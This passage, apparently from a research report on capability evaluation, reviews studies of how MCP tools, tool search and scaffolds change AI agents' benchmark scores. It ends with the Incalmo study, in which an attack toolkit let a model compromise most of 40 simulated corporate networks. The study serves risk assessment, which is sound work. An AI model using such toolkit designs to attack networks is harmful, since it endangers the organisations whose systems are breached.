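The first and last rows both use o3 as the main model. In Agent-S2.5, a second model helps o3 find the right place on the screen. With that help and no MCP tools, o3 completed 47.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 25.2 per cent when it worked alone with all the tools. Adding the tools to Agent-S2.5 raised its score by only 2.4 percentage points. This suggests that o3 alone mostly had trouble with clicking, and that the tools helped it largely by letting it avoid clicking.

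Of the 264 candidate tools the researchers began with, 72 were code that o3 had written to solve the benchmark's own tasks. Reviewers removed duplicates and tools that fitted only one task, but the rest probably still suited the benchmark better than tools written by programmers with no connection to it. Since o3 wrote those 72, it could presumably have written similar code during the tasks if it had been able to run it. The experiment therefore shows how much a model loses when it has to work with a mouse, but provides little evidence of what new tools would add to an agent with a command line.

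The smaller gains are also uncertain. When Jia and colleagues listed the tool descriptions in random instead of alphabetical order, Gemini's score at 15 steps rose by 2.2 points. Claude's gain at 50 steps, 3.2 points, isn't much larger.

These scores are from 2025, and newer models are much better at operating software through a screen or browser. Bechard and colleagues tested models on office tasks in early 2026, and the leading ones completed 69 to 80 per cent of the tasks with only a browser. The tasks differ from OSWorld's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but there are now fewer failures of this kind for ready-made tools to fix.

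### Looking up answers to self-contained questions

In *Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), added tools usually made the results worse. The researchers gave six models access to 30 sets of MCP tools, including web search, Wikipedia, the calculation service Wolfram Alpha and the programming forum Stack Overflow, and tested them on 25 existing sets of questions covering general knowledge, reasoning and short programming exercises. Scores fell by an average of 9.5 per cent. They fell by 1.4 per cent in knowledge, 10.2 per cent in reasoning and 17.0 per cent in programming, although the scores in the paper's table imply about 14 per cent for programming. These are relative changes, so a fall from 80 to 72 correct answers counts as 10 per cent.

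Most of these questions contained all the information a capable model needed. For example, a reading-comprehension question includes its passage, and a programming exercise describes the function to write. Searching the web therefore adds little useful information, so *a* stays small while *b* can grow.

Song and colleagues also told the models to use the tools and analysed only the runs in which they did, so they measured the effect of making a search rather than the effect of having search available. Since users can leave unhelpful tools unconnected, these losses don't lower C\*.

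GPT-4 was an exception on a set of mathematics problems. It had the lowest score of the six models without tools, at 39 per cent, but rose to 65 per cent with them. Claude-4 fell from 70 to 60 per cent on the same problems. A tool that does the algebra helps a model that often makes algebra mistakes, but it helps a more accurate model less and can still lead it to wrong answers.

Song and colleagues suspect that irrelevant text from the tools interfered with the models' reasoning. But the amount of added text predicts the losses poorly. On the knowledge questions, the tools increased the text Claude-4 had to process from 0.04 million to 9.46 million tokens, the largest increase in the experiment, yet its scores fell by only 3.3 per cent. On the programming exercises, Qwen-2.5 had the smallest increase of the six models and by far the largest fall in scores. The content of the text, and how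 well each model could ignore the useless parts, probably mattered more than its length.

A separate part of the study shows the opposite problem, in which models fail to use tools they need. Song and colleagues wrote 160 questions that required outside information, such as the current weather, but did not mention the tools. GPT-4 called a suitable tool in 10 per cent of cases and Claude-4 in 38 per cent. After a one-sentence follow-up message, those figures rose to 34 and 86 per cent. An experimenter who relied on the first reply would have missed much of the benefit of connecting the tools.

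### Replacing a browser

The tasks in *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) required outside access. They were set in a simulated software company with project-management, code-hosting, file-storage and chat services, where language models played the employees. Every agent could run Python and shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. One group also had a text-based browser. A second group instead had a search function that let it find and call thousands of specialised MCP tools. A third group had a short list of tools that the researchers had chosen for each task.

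Agents earned half of the score for reaching intermediate goals and the other half for completing the whole task. The average scores on 175 tasks were:

| Model | Browser | Tools found by search | Tools chosen by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 30.5 | 45.4 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.7 | 37.1 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.4 | 32.1 | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.1 | 48.8 | 56.4 |
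| GPT-5 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 54.5 |

On average, the searchable tools added 5.4 points and the chosen tools added 13.8. The 13.8-point gain comes partly from help with the task itself, because a list of the four or five tools needed for a job also hints at how to do it. The 5.4-point gain is closer to what a user would get by connecting a large collection of tools.

How much a model gains from tools can depend on whether it has to find them itself. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse when it had to search for tools than when it used a browser, but it gained 16 points when the researchers chose the tools for it. GPT-5 did almost as well with search as with the chosen tools. But it had already done well with the browser, so even with the right tools chosen for it, it gained only 4.2 points.

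For GPT-5, the specialised tools mainly saved money. The average cost per task fell from $2.20 with the browser to $0.85 with tool search, so someone with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts. More attempts can raise the chance of at least one success even when the score for a single attempt barely changes.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding tools, because the agents with MCP tools didn't have the browser. An agent with both might have done better than either group, or it might have wasted time choosing between them. The browser also showed pages only as text, so the baseline might have been stronger if the agent could see the pages.

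### Adding tools to a command line

According to the argument from general-purpose tools, an agent that already has a command line, internet access and the necessary credentials should gain little from added MCP tools. Bechard and colleagues' main comparison, described earlier, tests this only indirectly, because it replaced the command line with MCP tools instead of adding the tools alongside it.

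A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to comparing a model with and without added tools. Bechard and colleagues added a browser to agents that already had a command line, and the agents controlled the browser through 21 tools on an MCP server.

| Model | Command line only | Command line and browser |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% ($0.56 per task) | 72.0% ($1.94 per task) |
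| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% ($1.22 per task) | 81.4% ($2.22 per task) |

Sonnet gained nothing overall, and Opus gained 2.7 points at nearly twice the cost. With 729 tasks and a standard error of about 1.5 points on each score, even Opus's gain could be partly due to chance.

Sonnet's average stayed flat, but what it could do changed. With the browser, it could act as a different user through a menu, which no agent had managed from the command line alone. It did worse on tasks such as filtering lists, where it made 30 to 50 browser calls and often ran out of turns, although a few command-line calls would have been enough. As a result, a and b both increased and nearly cancelled out.

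A capability assessment needs to examine which tasks an agent can newly complete as well as how many. If a threshold concerned taking over other people's accounts, the change on the user-switching tasks would matter a great deal, even if the average score stayed the same. The change here was small, since only ten of the 330 tasks on that platform involved switching users, and the agent already had an administrator's permissions.

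On the same platform, the command-line agent completed 55 tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent completed 51 that the command-line agent failed. Bechard and colleagues calculate that choosing the right agent for each task would have completed 89.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with about 73 per cent for either agent alone. This overstates the potential gain from adding a browser. An agent that fails a task once may succeed on a second attempt, so two runs with the same tools would also complete more tasks between them than either did alone.

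Agents can also make some of their own additions. When Bechard and colleagues let Sonnet save notes and scripts for later tasks, its success rate rose by 1.6 to 5.3 points, depending on the platform. The average cost also fell by 44 per cent on the ServiceNow platform. The largest gain in success came on ERPNext, a less common business system with some confusing field names. Sonnet saved only two files on GitLab, which it apparently knew well. Published tools may likewise help most with systems the model knows least about.

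### The same actions in a different form

In the GitHub task that Alier Forment and colleagues set, agents completed 16 of 19 runs whether they used MCP or the command line. When the researchers repeated the runs that used locally hosted models, agents completed 25 of 29 with each interface. These samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference in reliability.

The study also shows that an experimenter can easily mistake a faulty setup for a weak tool. In one run, the MCP server received the name of a credential instead of the credential itself, so GitHub rejected every request. The agent called the tools, finished some of the work and ended normally. The run's cost and score looked like those of an ordinary failure, and only a remark in the agent's final message revealed the mistake. After the researchers corrected the setting, the agent succeeded in all three repeats. A capability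 assessment with the same fault would understate the model's ability.

The experiments by Shi and colleagues, which presented identical actions as either MCP tools or typed commands, suggest that stronger models may be less sensitive to the form. DeepSeek-v4-Flash had the best overall results of the six models, and its scores with the two forms differed by less than four points in all three environments. Qwen3-14B's scores differed by nearly 37 points in one environment. The trend isn't smooth, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, also among the better models, scored 10.5 points higher with MCP in the same environment.

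Some of these differences come from the scaffold. Shi and colleagues wrote a controller that prompts the model to choose an action first and then write it in the required format. If the format is wrong, the controller prompts the model to correct it without reconsidering the action. In the household environment, this raised Gemini's score by 9.0 points with MCP and by 1.5 points with commands, so the measured difference between the two depends on whether the controller is used.

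An agent's results can also depend on how the publisher divides a server's functions into tools. In *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) packaged the same functions for connected devices and sensors in four ways. Task completion was 16.4 per cent better with four tools than with many small ones, and 33.6 per cent better than with one large tool. Bechard and colleagues, by contrast, found that one general tool for API requests worked very well. How well a single tool works seems to depend on its design and on how well the model knows the system behind it. A publisher could therefore improve an agent's results by reorganising a server's tools, without adding any functions.

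### Better scaffolds or better tools

New tools often come with new scaffolds, so experimenters have to separate the effects of the two. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked at data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public index of agents' accuracy and cost, and concluded that in some cases the choice of scaffold matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five recent models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason through several steps. One scaffold, ReAct, was a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. The other two made the model plan first, and one of these also made it review its progress. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points when Starace excluded attempts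 affected by a software fault, and by 14 points when those attempts counted as failures.

Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The results didn't support this. Among the three Claude models, the most capable had the largest gap on the harder questions after the faulty attempts were excluded.

Part of that gap may come from differences in the scaffolds' tools. ReAct had a browser, while the other two had a web-search tool and a text editor. Tools can't explain all of the gap, since Claude Haiku 4.5's results on the easier questions differed clearly between the two scaffolds that shared a tool set. Starace also ran all the models without their extended reasoning modes, and a separate planning step may help less when a model already plans at length before it acts.

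METR compared its own scaffolds with the products that programmers use. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Critics say METR's simple scaffolds make models look weaker than they are. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that METR never tests models inside Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI.

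METR reported a more careful comparison in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's own Triframe, which generates several possible actions and picks the best. METR then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

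The commercial products had some advantages, including more elaborate instructions and, in Codex, a better tool for editing files. But their makers designed them for people who check in and answer questions. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, although no user was there to respond. METR quadrupled the token limit for Opus in Claude Code, and the model's time horizon barely changed. The adapters that connected the products to METR's system were somewhat rough, so better ones might have raised the scores moderately.

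These results are compatible with Starace's large gaps because METR compared each product with the default scaffold that seemed to suit the model better (ReAct for Opus and Triframe for GPT-5). Testers who use only one scaffold could miss a lot of a model's capability, but trying two or three sensible ones and keeping the best may already capture most of what a commercial product would add.

### Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

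The two experiments from 2025 that required outside access suggest that better agents gain less from added tools. In *OSWorld-MCP*, the tools added 12.4 points for o3 alone but 3.2 for Claude Sonnet 4. In *TheMCPCompany*, the chosen tools added 20.1 points for o3 and 4.2 for GPT-5.

Percentage points can exaggerate such a pattern, because an agent that already succeeds often has fewer failures left to fix. Comparing odds (successes per failure) allows for this. At 50 steps, the *OSWorld-MCP* tools multiplied o3's odds by 2.3, Claude's by 1.14 and Agent-S2.5's by 1.10, so agents with higher starting scores still gained less. Chance may also have contributed, since a model that is unlucky in the baseline runs will seem to have a low starting score and a large gain. But Jia and colleagues averaged three runs, and luck is unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between o3 and Claude.

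Despite this pattern, better models don't always gain less from tools. Qwen2.5-VL started almost level with o3 and gained less than one point, apparently because it used the tools badly. GPT-5-mini needed the researchers to find its tools. In the experiment with a command line and a browser, the stronger Claude model gained slightly more than the weaker one. A model has to be good enough to use a tool before the tool can help it, so for any fixed set of tasks the gain probably rises with ability at first, then falls as the model becomes able to do the tasks without the tool.

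If added tools help little because the model already completes most of the tasks, the gain should be large on harder tasks. A model that completes 95 per cent of a set of office tasks can gain at most five percentage points from added tools. The same model might complete 20 per cent of a set of network attacks, which leaves a good tool much more room to help. Developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities near the limits of what their models can do, so small gains on nearly solved office tasks are weak evidence that gains near those thresholds will be small.

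Gains from access may not shrink as models improve. A better model can click more accurately or write its own script, so it no longer needs a tool for those tasks, but it still can't place an order through an interface that has no way to order. Bechard and colleagues tested four leading models, and none could make up for the functions missing from the narrow MCP tools. The models were of roughly similar strength, so this is only a limited test of whether a better model could.

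To test the pattern properly, researchers would need several generations of models and tasks of varying difficulty. They would give every agent a command line and the same credentials, then add tools that either save effort or give new access. The gain from effort-saving tools should shrink as models improve, while the gain from tools that give new access should depend mostly on what the agent could already reach.

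### From office tasks to dangerous ones

Nearly all of these experiments use office work, coding, household simulations or general questions. Bechard and colleagues say most of their tasks need only a handful of API calls on a single system. A dangerous task may take hundreds of steps or depend on one specialist program, so an average gain on office tasks can't be used directly as an estimate of the gain in a capability assessment.

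The experiments also report averages for tools the researchers selected, whereas C\* depends on the most helpful tools. The average effect of 158 tools could be small even if one of them made a particular attack much easier. Conversely, some of the large gains in 2025 came from tools that suited the benchmark unusually well.

Holding the instructions fixed makes a comparison fair but can hide part of a tool's value. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, a short follow-up message more than doubled how often Claude-4 used tools it needed. New tools may also need new instructions before they help a model much. An experimenter who changes only T measures the effect of connecting a tool and doing nothing else, but users who want a better result will also adjust the prompt and the scaffold. To estimate C\*, testers would have to repeat their elicitation work with the new tools connected, and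 none of these comparisons includes that work.

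## Experiments with very large numbers of tools

People have published about 1.3 million tools, but an agent can't read a list that long. This supply matters to a given model only if the model can find the few tools a task needs.

### What fits in the context

If a host lists N tools with descriptions of t tokens each, the list uses N × t tokens of the model's context. In *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, Zhang (2026) counted 59,278 tokens for the 257 tools in the benchmark MCP-Bench, or about 231 per tool.

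At that rate, a model with a context of one million tokens could hold about 4,300 tools, with no room left for the user's request. All 1.3 million tools would take about 307 million tokens. Even one tool for each of the 58,915 distinct functions would take 13.6 million tokens.

Many tools have longer descriptions. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a range of 200 to 800 tokens per tool. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, published in November 2025, five common servers with 58 tools use about 55,000 tokens, or about 950 per tool. A million-token context would hold only about 1,050 tools of that size. The host also sends the list again each time it calls the model, so a long list adds to the cost of every step.

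Accuracy can fall abruptly as tools are added. *Tool-Schema Compression Enables Agentic RAG Under Constrained Context Budgets* (2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4, with a 200,000-token context, on made-up sets of tools. The model's accuracy stayed at about 77 per cent with 50 to 300 tools. At about 494 tools, the descriptions overflowed the context and accuracy fell to zero. Shorter descriptions let the same model work with at least 803 tools, so the failure came from a lack of space rather than an inability to choose among so many tools.

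### Interference between tools

Tools can also interfere with each other when the context window has plenty of space. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that work well separately make an agent less effective when combined. The agent may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail altogether.

An agent might be able to use GitHub through a browser, a command line and an MCP server. It has to choose among them at every step, and they don't share state. If the agent switches to another branch in the browser, the command line stays on the old one. A login that works for the MCP server doesn't log the browser in.

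Microsoft's researchers started 1,470 servers and examined their tools. They found that 775 tools shared a name with another tool, and that 32 servers each offered a tool called "search". Some hosts add the server's name to each tool's name to tell them apart, while others report an error. Many more tools had different but confusingly similar names, such as `web_search`, `search_web` and `websearch`.

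The tools' results also caused problems. Half of the tools the researchers managed to call returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one returned an average of 557,766, more than fits in GPT-5's context window. Servers also often failed to flag errors. A language model judged that 3,536 of the 5,983 results without an error flag described a failure. One academic search tool told the agent to retry with "0 or fewer IDs". An agent that mistakes an error message for a normal result may carry on with bad data.

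In experiments, older models did steadily worse as the list of tools grew. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, chose the right tool 9 to 10 percentage points less often with 100 tools than with ten. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which results got clearly worse as the number of MCP tools rose from one to 11,100. Claude Sonnet 4's results stayed flat up to 300 tools, which suggests that better models can handle longer lists, at least when the tools are easy to tell apart.

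### Retrieving tools by similarity

The usual way round the limit is to show the model only the tools that look relevant. A common version works as follows:

1. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers (a vector), converts every tool description once, in advance. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. When a request arrives, the same model converts it to a vector q.
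3. The software compares q with each tool's vector d by the cosine of the angle between them, q·d / (|q| |d|).
4. The host puts the k tools with the highest scores into the context.

The list now takes k × t tokens however large the catalogue is. With k = 16 and 231 tokens per tool, that is about 3,700 tokens. A computer can easily compare one request with a million vectors, so the difficulty is accuracy.

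As the catalogue grows, more tools are similar to the right one. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) gives the example of two heat calculators with slightly different assumptions, where either can displace the other from the shortlist. In that study, using a library of 500 scientific tools instead of 100 sometimes lowered the share of problems solved.

The largest catalogue in these experiments had 46,984 functions from public web services. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (Zhang, Surana and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, compared two ways of searching it. The first used the request itself. In the second, a model described imaginary tools that would do the job, and the software then looked for real tools that resembled them. The first method worked better when one service was enough, often because the user had named it, and the second worked better when the task needed several services.

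Neither method was very good. With a shortlist of 20, searching with the request found 52 per cent of the functions needed for single-service tasks. For tasks that combined related services, it found 23 per cent, and searching with imaginary tools found 30 per cent. Both methods found fewer of the right functions as the catalogue grew from 1,000 to 46,984. The model then chose at least 96 per cent of its functions from the shortlist, so it rarely made up for what the search had missed. The Apple team did not run the chosen functions, and some tasks could probably have been done with other functions.

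A catalogue with one tool for each distinct MCP function would be only about a quarter larger than Apple's. The full supply of MCP tools is 28 times as large, and much of the difference is near-duplicates. Near-duplicates crowd the shortlist, but they also mean the search has more than one acceptable answer.

### One missing tool

A task that needs several tools usually fails if the search misses one. If a search finds each needed tool with probability r, independently of the others, it finds all n with probability rⁿ. With r = 0.9, that probability is 53 per cent for six tools and 35 per cent for ten.

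Zhang, at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, measured how often different methods found every tool a task needed. The tests used 103 tasks from MCP-Bench and 345 from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps with 456 functions. The table shows the results for shortlists of 16 tools.

| Search method | MCP-Bench | AppWorld | Language-model calls per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 12.6% | 0.0% | 0 |
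| Matching meaning (two embedding models) | 27.2% and 33.0% | 2.0% and 6.4% | 0 |
| Splitting the request into parts first | 35.9% | 3.5% | 1 |
| Following links between tools that depend on each other | 24.3% | 9.6% | 0 |
| A model working down through categories | 39.8% | 30.1% | 38 and 31 (medians) |
| A search model trained on example tasks | 58.3% | 32.8% | 0 |

The trained search model found 88.7 per cent of the individual tools on MCP-Bench but found the complete set for only 58.3 per cent of the tasks. This is higher than the 49 per cent the formula predicts for six tools, probably because the misses cluster in the harder requests. The training needed only 75 to 90 labelled examples, but they had to come from the same catalogue, and nobody has such examples for every published tool.

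Zhang then gave an agent the trained model's shortlists for 60 AppWorld tasks. The agent finished all 21 tasks with complete shortlists but only two of the 39 with incomplete ones. Some of those 39 were harder, but the agent finished 26 of them when given exactly the right functions. The missing functions therefore caused most of the failures.

These figures come from a single search before the agent starts work. On AppWorld, 58 per cent of the functions that the trained model missed ranked 17th to 50th, so a longer shortlist would have included many of them. An agent that notices a function is missing could also search again.

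### A search tool for the model

Anthropic's tool search lets the model look up tools as it needs them. The application sends Anthropic all the tool descriptions, but the model's context at first contains only a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and perhaps a few tools the model uses often. When the model needs another tool, it writes a query such as "github". The search tool matches the query against names and descriptions, and the full descriptions of the best matches, typically three to five tools, enter the context. The model can then use those tools or try another query.

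In Anthropic's example with more than 50 MCP tools, tool search reduced the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In the company's internal MCP tests with large tool libraries, it raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49 to 74 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent. This roughly halved Opus 4's errors and cut Opus 4.5's by 42 per cent. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tools or tasks in these tests, so the gains may not carry over to a much larger catalogue.

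Strong models can do well even with a crude search tool. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), agents had to find the tools they needed among 511 by matching keywords. The three strongest models found 87 to 88 per cent of the expected tools, while a weaker one, GLM 4.6V, found 70 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 found tools almost equally well, so the difference in their overall results came from what they did after finding the tools.

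An agent may not be able to tell from descriptions alone which of several similar tools will work. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) presents a method that lets an agent try candidates in separate branches before adopting one, and tests the method on a catalogue of 1,897 tools. The method needs no retraining, so users can add it to an existing model. Trying tools is harder when they send emails or spend money, because the agent can't easily undo a failed attempt.

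### Sorting tools by function

Another approach is to arrange the tools in a tree of categories. Tang and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas using their own map of functions. In one condition, the model saw all the tools in a single list. In the other, it started at the top of the tree, opened every branch that might be relevant and no others, and chose from the tools that remained. Both conditions offered the same tools, about 15 per task on average.

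Sorting raised the share of tasks passed for all four models in the test, by 9 points for GPT-5.6-Luna, 8 for GPT-5.4, 2 for GPT-5.5 and 1 for GPT-5.6-Terra. The researchers then gave GPT-5.6-Luna extra tools chosen at random:

| Extra tools | Single list | Sorted by function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 70% |
| 30 | 64% | 64% |
| 50 | 54% | 66% |

The 12-point gain with 50 extra tools fits the idea that sorting helps most when the list is crowded. But the single-list score rose by three points when the researchers added 30 irrelevant tools, which suggests that chance can move these scores by several points. Sorting also made the model plan which tools to use before it started. Some of the gain may come from this planning, and testing the model with the same planning step on the single list would show how much.

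No task in this experiment had more than 80 tools, but a tree could in principle handle far more. With 20 branches at each level, four levels could hold 160,000 functions. A model that followed one branch at each level would read only 80 headings to reach any of the 58,915 functions. If it chose correctly 95 per cent of the time at each level, it would reach the right function in 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent, of cases. Following several branches at once would reduce the misses but require more reading. In practice, the category method in Zhang's comparison took about five minutes per request, even with only 257 tools to search on MCP-Bench.

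### Calling tools from code

Search shortens the list of tool descriptions, but the results of tool calls can still fill the context. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes a way to keep most of those results out. The host presents the tools as functions in a programming environment, for example with one file per tool. The model opens the files it needs and writes a program that calls those tools. The program runs outside the model and passes results from one tool to the next, and only what it prints enters the context.

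Suppose a manager asks which members of a 20-person team have overspent their travel budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model requests each person's expenses and reads the results, more than 2,000 lines in all. If it writes code instead, a loop adds up the expenses and compares each total with the budget, and the model reads only the names of the two or three people who overspent.

On complex research tasks, calling tools from code cut Anthropic's average token use by 37 per cent, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose from 25.6 to 28.5 per cent. Anthropic also gives an example of a much larger reduction, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but it illustrates a single workflow, and Anthropic reports no measure of success for it. In a later test, described in Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, Claude Sonnet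 4.6 and Opus 4.6 could filter web pages with code before reading them. Their performance on two search benchmarks improved by an average of 11 per cent, and they used 24 per cent fewer input tokens.

In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues independently compared the two designs. They ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 34 MCP-Bench tasks that used one, two or three servers. When tool descriptions and results were in the context, the agents often took dozens of turns. When the agents used code instead, they usually needed only one or two runs of a program, used fewer tokens and finished sooner on average. The quality of the results was about the same for most tasks.

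Code did worse on some of the three-server tasks. The model had to plan the whole job in advance, and sometimes it left out a branch it needed. An agent that reads each result before choosing the next step can recover from this more easily. Code worked best when one result led to many independent calls, as in the travel example, while step-by-step calls suited open-ended reading and summarising. These were older models, and newer ones may write more complete programs. Felendler and colleagues suggest choosing the design to suit the task, and an agent with access to both designs could make that choice itself.

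### Scores on MCP-Atlas and MCP-Bench

Models have become much better at using small sets of MCP tools. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark run by the data company Scale AI, has 1,000 tasks that typically take three to six tool calls. Each task has a list of facts that a correct answer must contain, and a model passes the task if it earns at least 75 per cent of the credit for them. Early results in Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas* ranged from 0.8 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick to 62.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-4o at 7.2 per cent and GPT-5 at 44.5 per cent.

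By late October 2026, Scale AI's leaderboard listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1 per cent, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2 and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the three is uncertain. LLM Reference's *MCP-Atlas*, a page that tracks published results, also includes a score of 89.2 from one of Meta's own model cards.

Part of the rise came from changes to the test. In April 2026, Scale AI introduced a better judge, let agents retry after temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Under the new rules, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69.8 per cent, 7.5 points more than before, although neither the model nor the tools had changed. The new judge may have marked more fairly, but the retries and the looser limit also let the model do more.

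These scores don't show that a model can use a catalogue of a million tools. MCP-Atlas offers only 10 to 25 tools per task, including everything the task needs. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice harder by adding ten unrelated servers to each task, with over 100 tools between them, and describing the task without naming any tools. One task is to explain why some melanoma patients become resistant to treatment, for which the benchmark lists 21 useful tools on two servers. LiveMCPBench puts more emphasis on finding tools, but its collection and that of MCP-Universe are also tiny compared with the number of tools publicly available.

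### Search methods that arrive after a model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and tool search six months later. The 25-point gain on its internal tests therefore came from a feature that didn't exist when the company assessed the model. In Zhang's AppWorld trial, the agent completed 23 of 60 tasks with the trained search model's shortlists. A perfect search would have raised that to about 47, assuming that the agent repeated its 21 successes.

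Tool search changes the scaffold s rather than the tool set T. The tools in a catalogue count as reachable whether or not the agent finds them, so better search adds no reachable actions. Better search raises the success rate C, and it can also raise C\* by making useful tools practical for people who would never have found them otherwise.

An expert attacker gains less from tool search, because someone who already knows which security program suits a task can connect that one tool and ignore the other million, much as the researchers did when they chose tools for the agents in *TheMCPCompany*. Search matters more for a novice, or for an agent that works unsupervised for days and develops needs nobody foresaw. An agent with a command line and internet access can already do a rough version of this search by looking through GitHub and the MCP directories.

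The effect of new tools may therefore come in jumps. Thousands of useful tools could accumulate for a year with little effect because agents rarely find them, and then a better search method could make them all usable within weeks. A developer that tracked only the number of published tools would miss this change, so it would also need to track improvements in search and rerun its tests after a large one.

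When an agent can search the whole catalogue and choose its own tools, a single configuration makes every pair of tools available. The covering designs discussed earlier needed at least 351,134 configurations because the tester had to decide which 100 tools to connect each time. But if an agent that searches fails a task, the testers have to check its queries to find out whether it lacked the ability or never found the right tool.

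## Experiments with specialist tools in cybersecurity and biology

Most comparisons of models with and without added tools use harmless tasks. In tests on computer attacks, a specialist toolkit raised success from almost none to almost complete. In biology, one large comparison found a much smaller gain, and the other studies did not test the same model without the tools.

### A toolkit for attacking simulated networks

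In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested models on 40 simulated company networks, each with 22 to 50 computers. Each model had to get through several machines to achieve a valuable goal, such as reaching a customer database or controlling an important server. The networks were undefended and had only publicly known weaknesses.

In the baseline condition, Claude Sonnet 4 had instructions that a specialist had helped to write and a command line on a computer with standard security programs. In the other condition, the same model worked through a toolkit, also called Incalmo, that offered five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or copying out data. The model decided which task to do next, and conventional software carried it out. The toolkit also recorded what the attack had uncovered and suggested routes to other machines. The model had five attempts at each network, each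 lasting up to 75 minutes.

| Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 networks | Command line | Toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a target in at least one attempt | 3 | 37 |
| Reached a target in all five attempts | 0 | 28 |
| Reached at least half of the targets | 0 | 21 |
| Reached every target | 0 | 9 |

The toolkit reached more targets than the command line on 37 of the 40 networks, and neither reached any on the other three. So the command line never succeeded where the toolkit failed. In the notation used for the office experiments, *a* is 34 out of 40 and *b* is zero, a gain of 85 percentage points. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

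If a developer had used these networks as its test and treated success on half of them as dangerous, testing with only the command line would have wrongly indicated that the model was safe. To prevent this error with a safety margin, the developer would have had to treat a score of 7.5 per cent as dangerous.

The toolkit probably added few or no new actions, because its software ultimately sends commands that a model could have typed. The argument from the command line may therefore be right about what an agent can do but a very poor guide to how often it succeeds. With only the command line, 47 to 90 per cent of the models' actions were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and network. The models also got many of the relevant commands wrong, and one failed step could hide everything that came after it.

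### Five broad tools and nineteen narrow ones

Singer and colleagues then tested how much each part of the toolkit contributed, using ten models and ten of the networks. With the full toolkit, each model succeeded on six to nine networks. When the researchers replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrower ones but kept the record-keeping, no model succeeded on any network. When they instead removed the model's access to the records, each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks than with the full toolkit.

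CAI, an open-source system that gives models a larger library of narrow MCP tools, also failed on all ten networks. Counting published tools would therefore be misleading, because a single MCP server that carried out whole stages of an attack could make far more difference than a hundred new servers for individual security programs.

The software couldn't complete the attacks without a model either. Caldera, an automated attack program with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, made little progress. But the model didn't have to be strong. Small models with the toolkit succeeded on nine of the ten networks, while large models with the command line succeeded on two. In a further trial on three networks, language models took over all five tasks from the conventional software, and every attack failed. The models could plan well enough but couldn't carry out the steps reliably.

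One reason for caution is that the same researchers built the toolkit and the networks. Anthropic, which took part in the research, acknowledged in a summary of the study's first version that some of the tools were suited to these scenarios in particular and that real networks would require new ones. The later version added 30 networks with algorithm-generated layouts to the original ten. The toolkit's success on most of the new networks suggests that it wasn't merely tailored to the first ones, but it still had ready-made ways to exploit the kinds of weakness the researchers had put in the networks.

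### Newer models with standard tools

That first version appeared in January 2025. Six models with the toolkit fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised four. Without it, none completed an attack. Claude Sonnet 3.5 took a single file from one network, and the others took nothing.

Later that year, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it on nine networks from the same research. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* explains that the company left out the toolkit because models had become more capable, and instead gave the models a command line with standard security programs. On five of the nine networks, no model reached a target.

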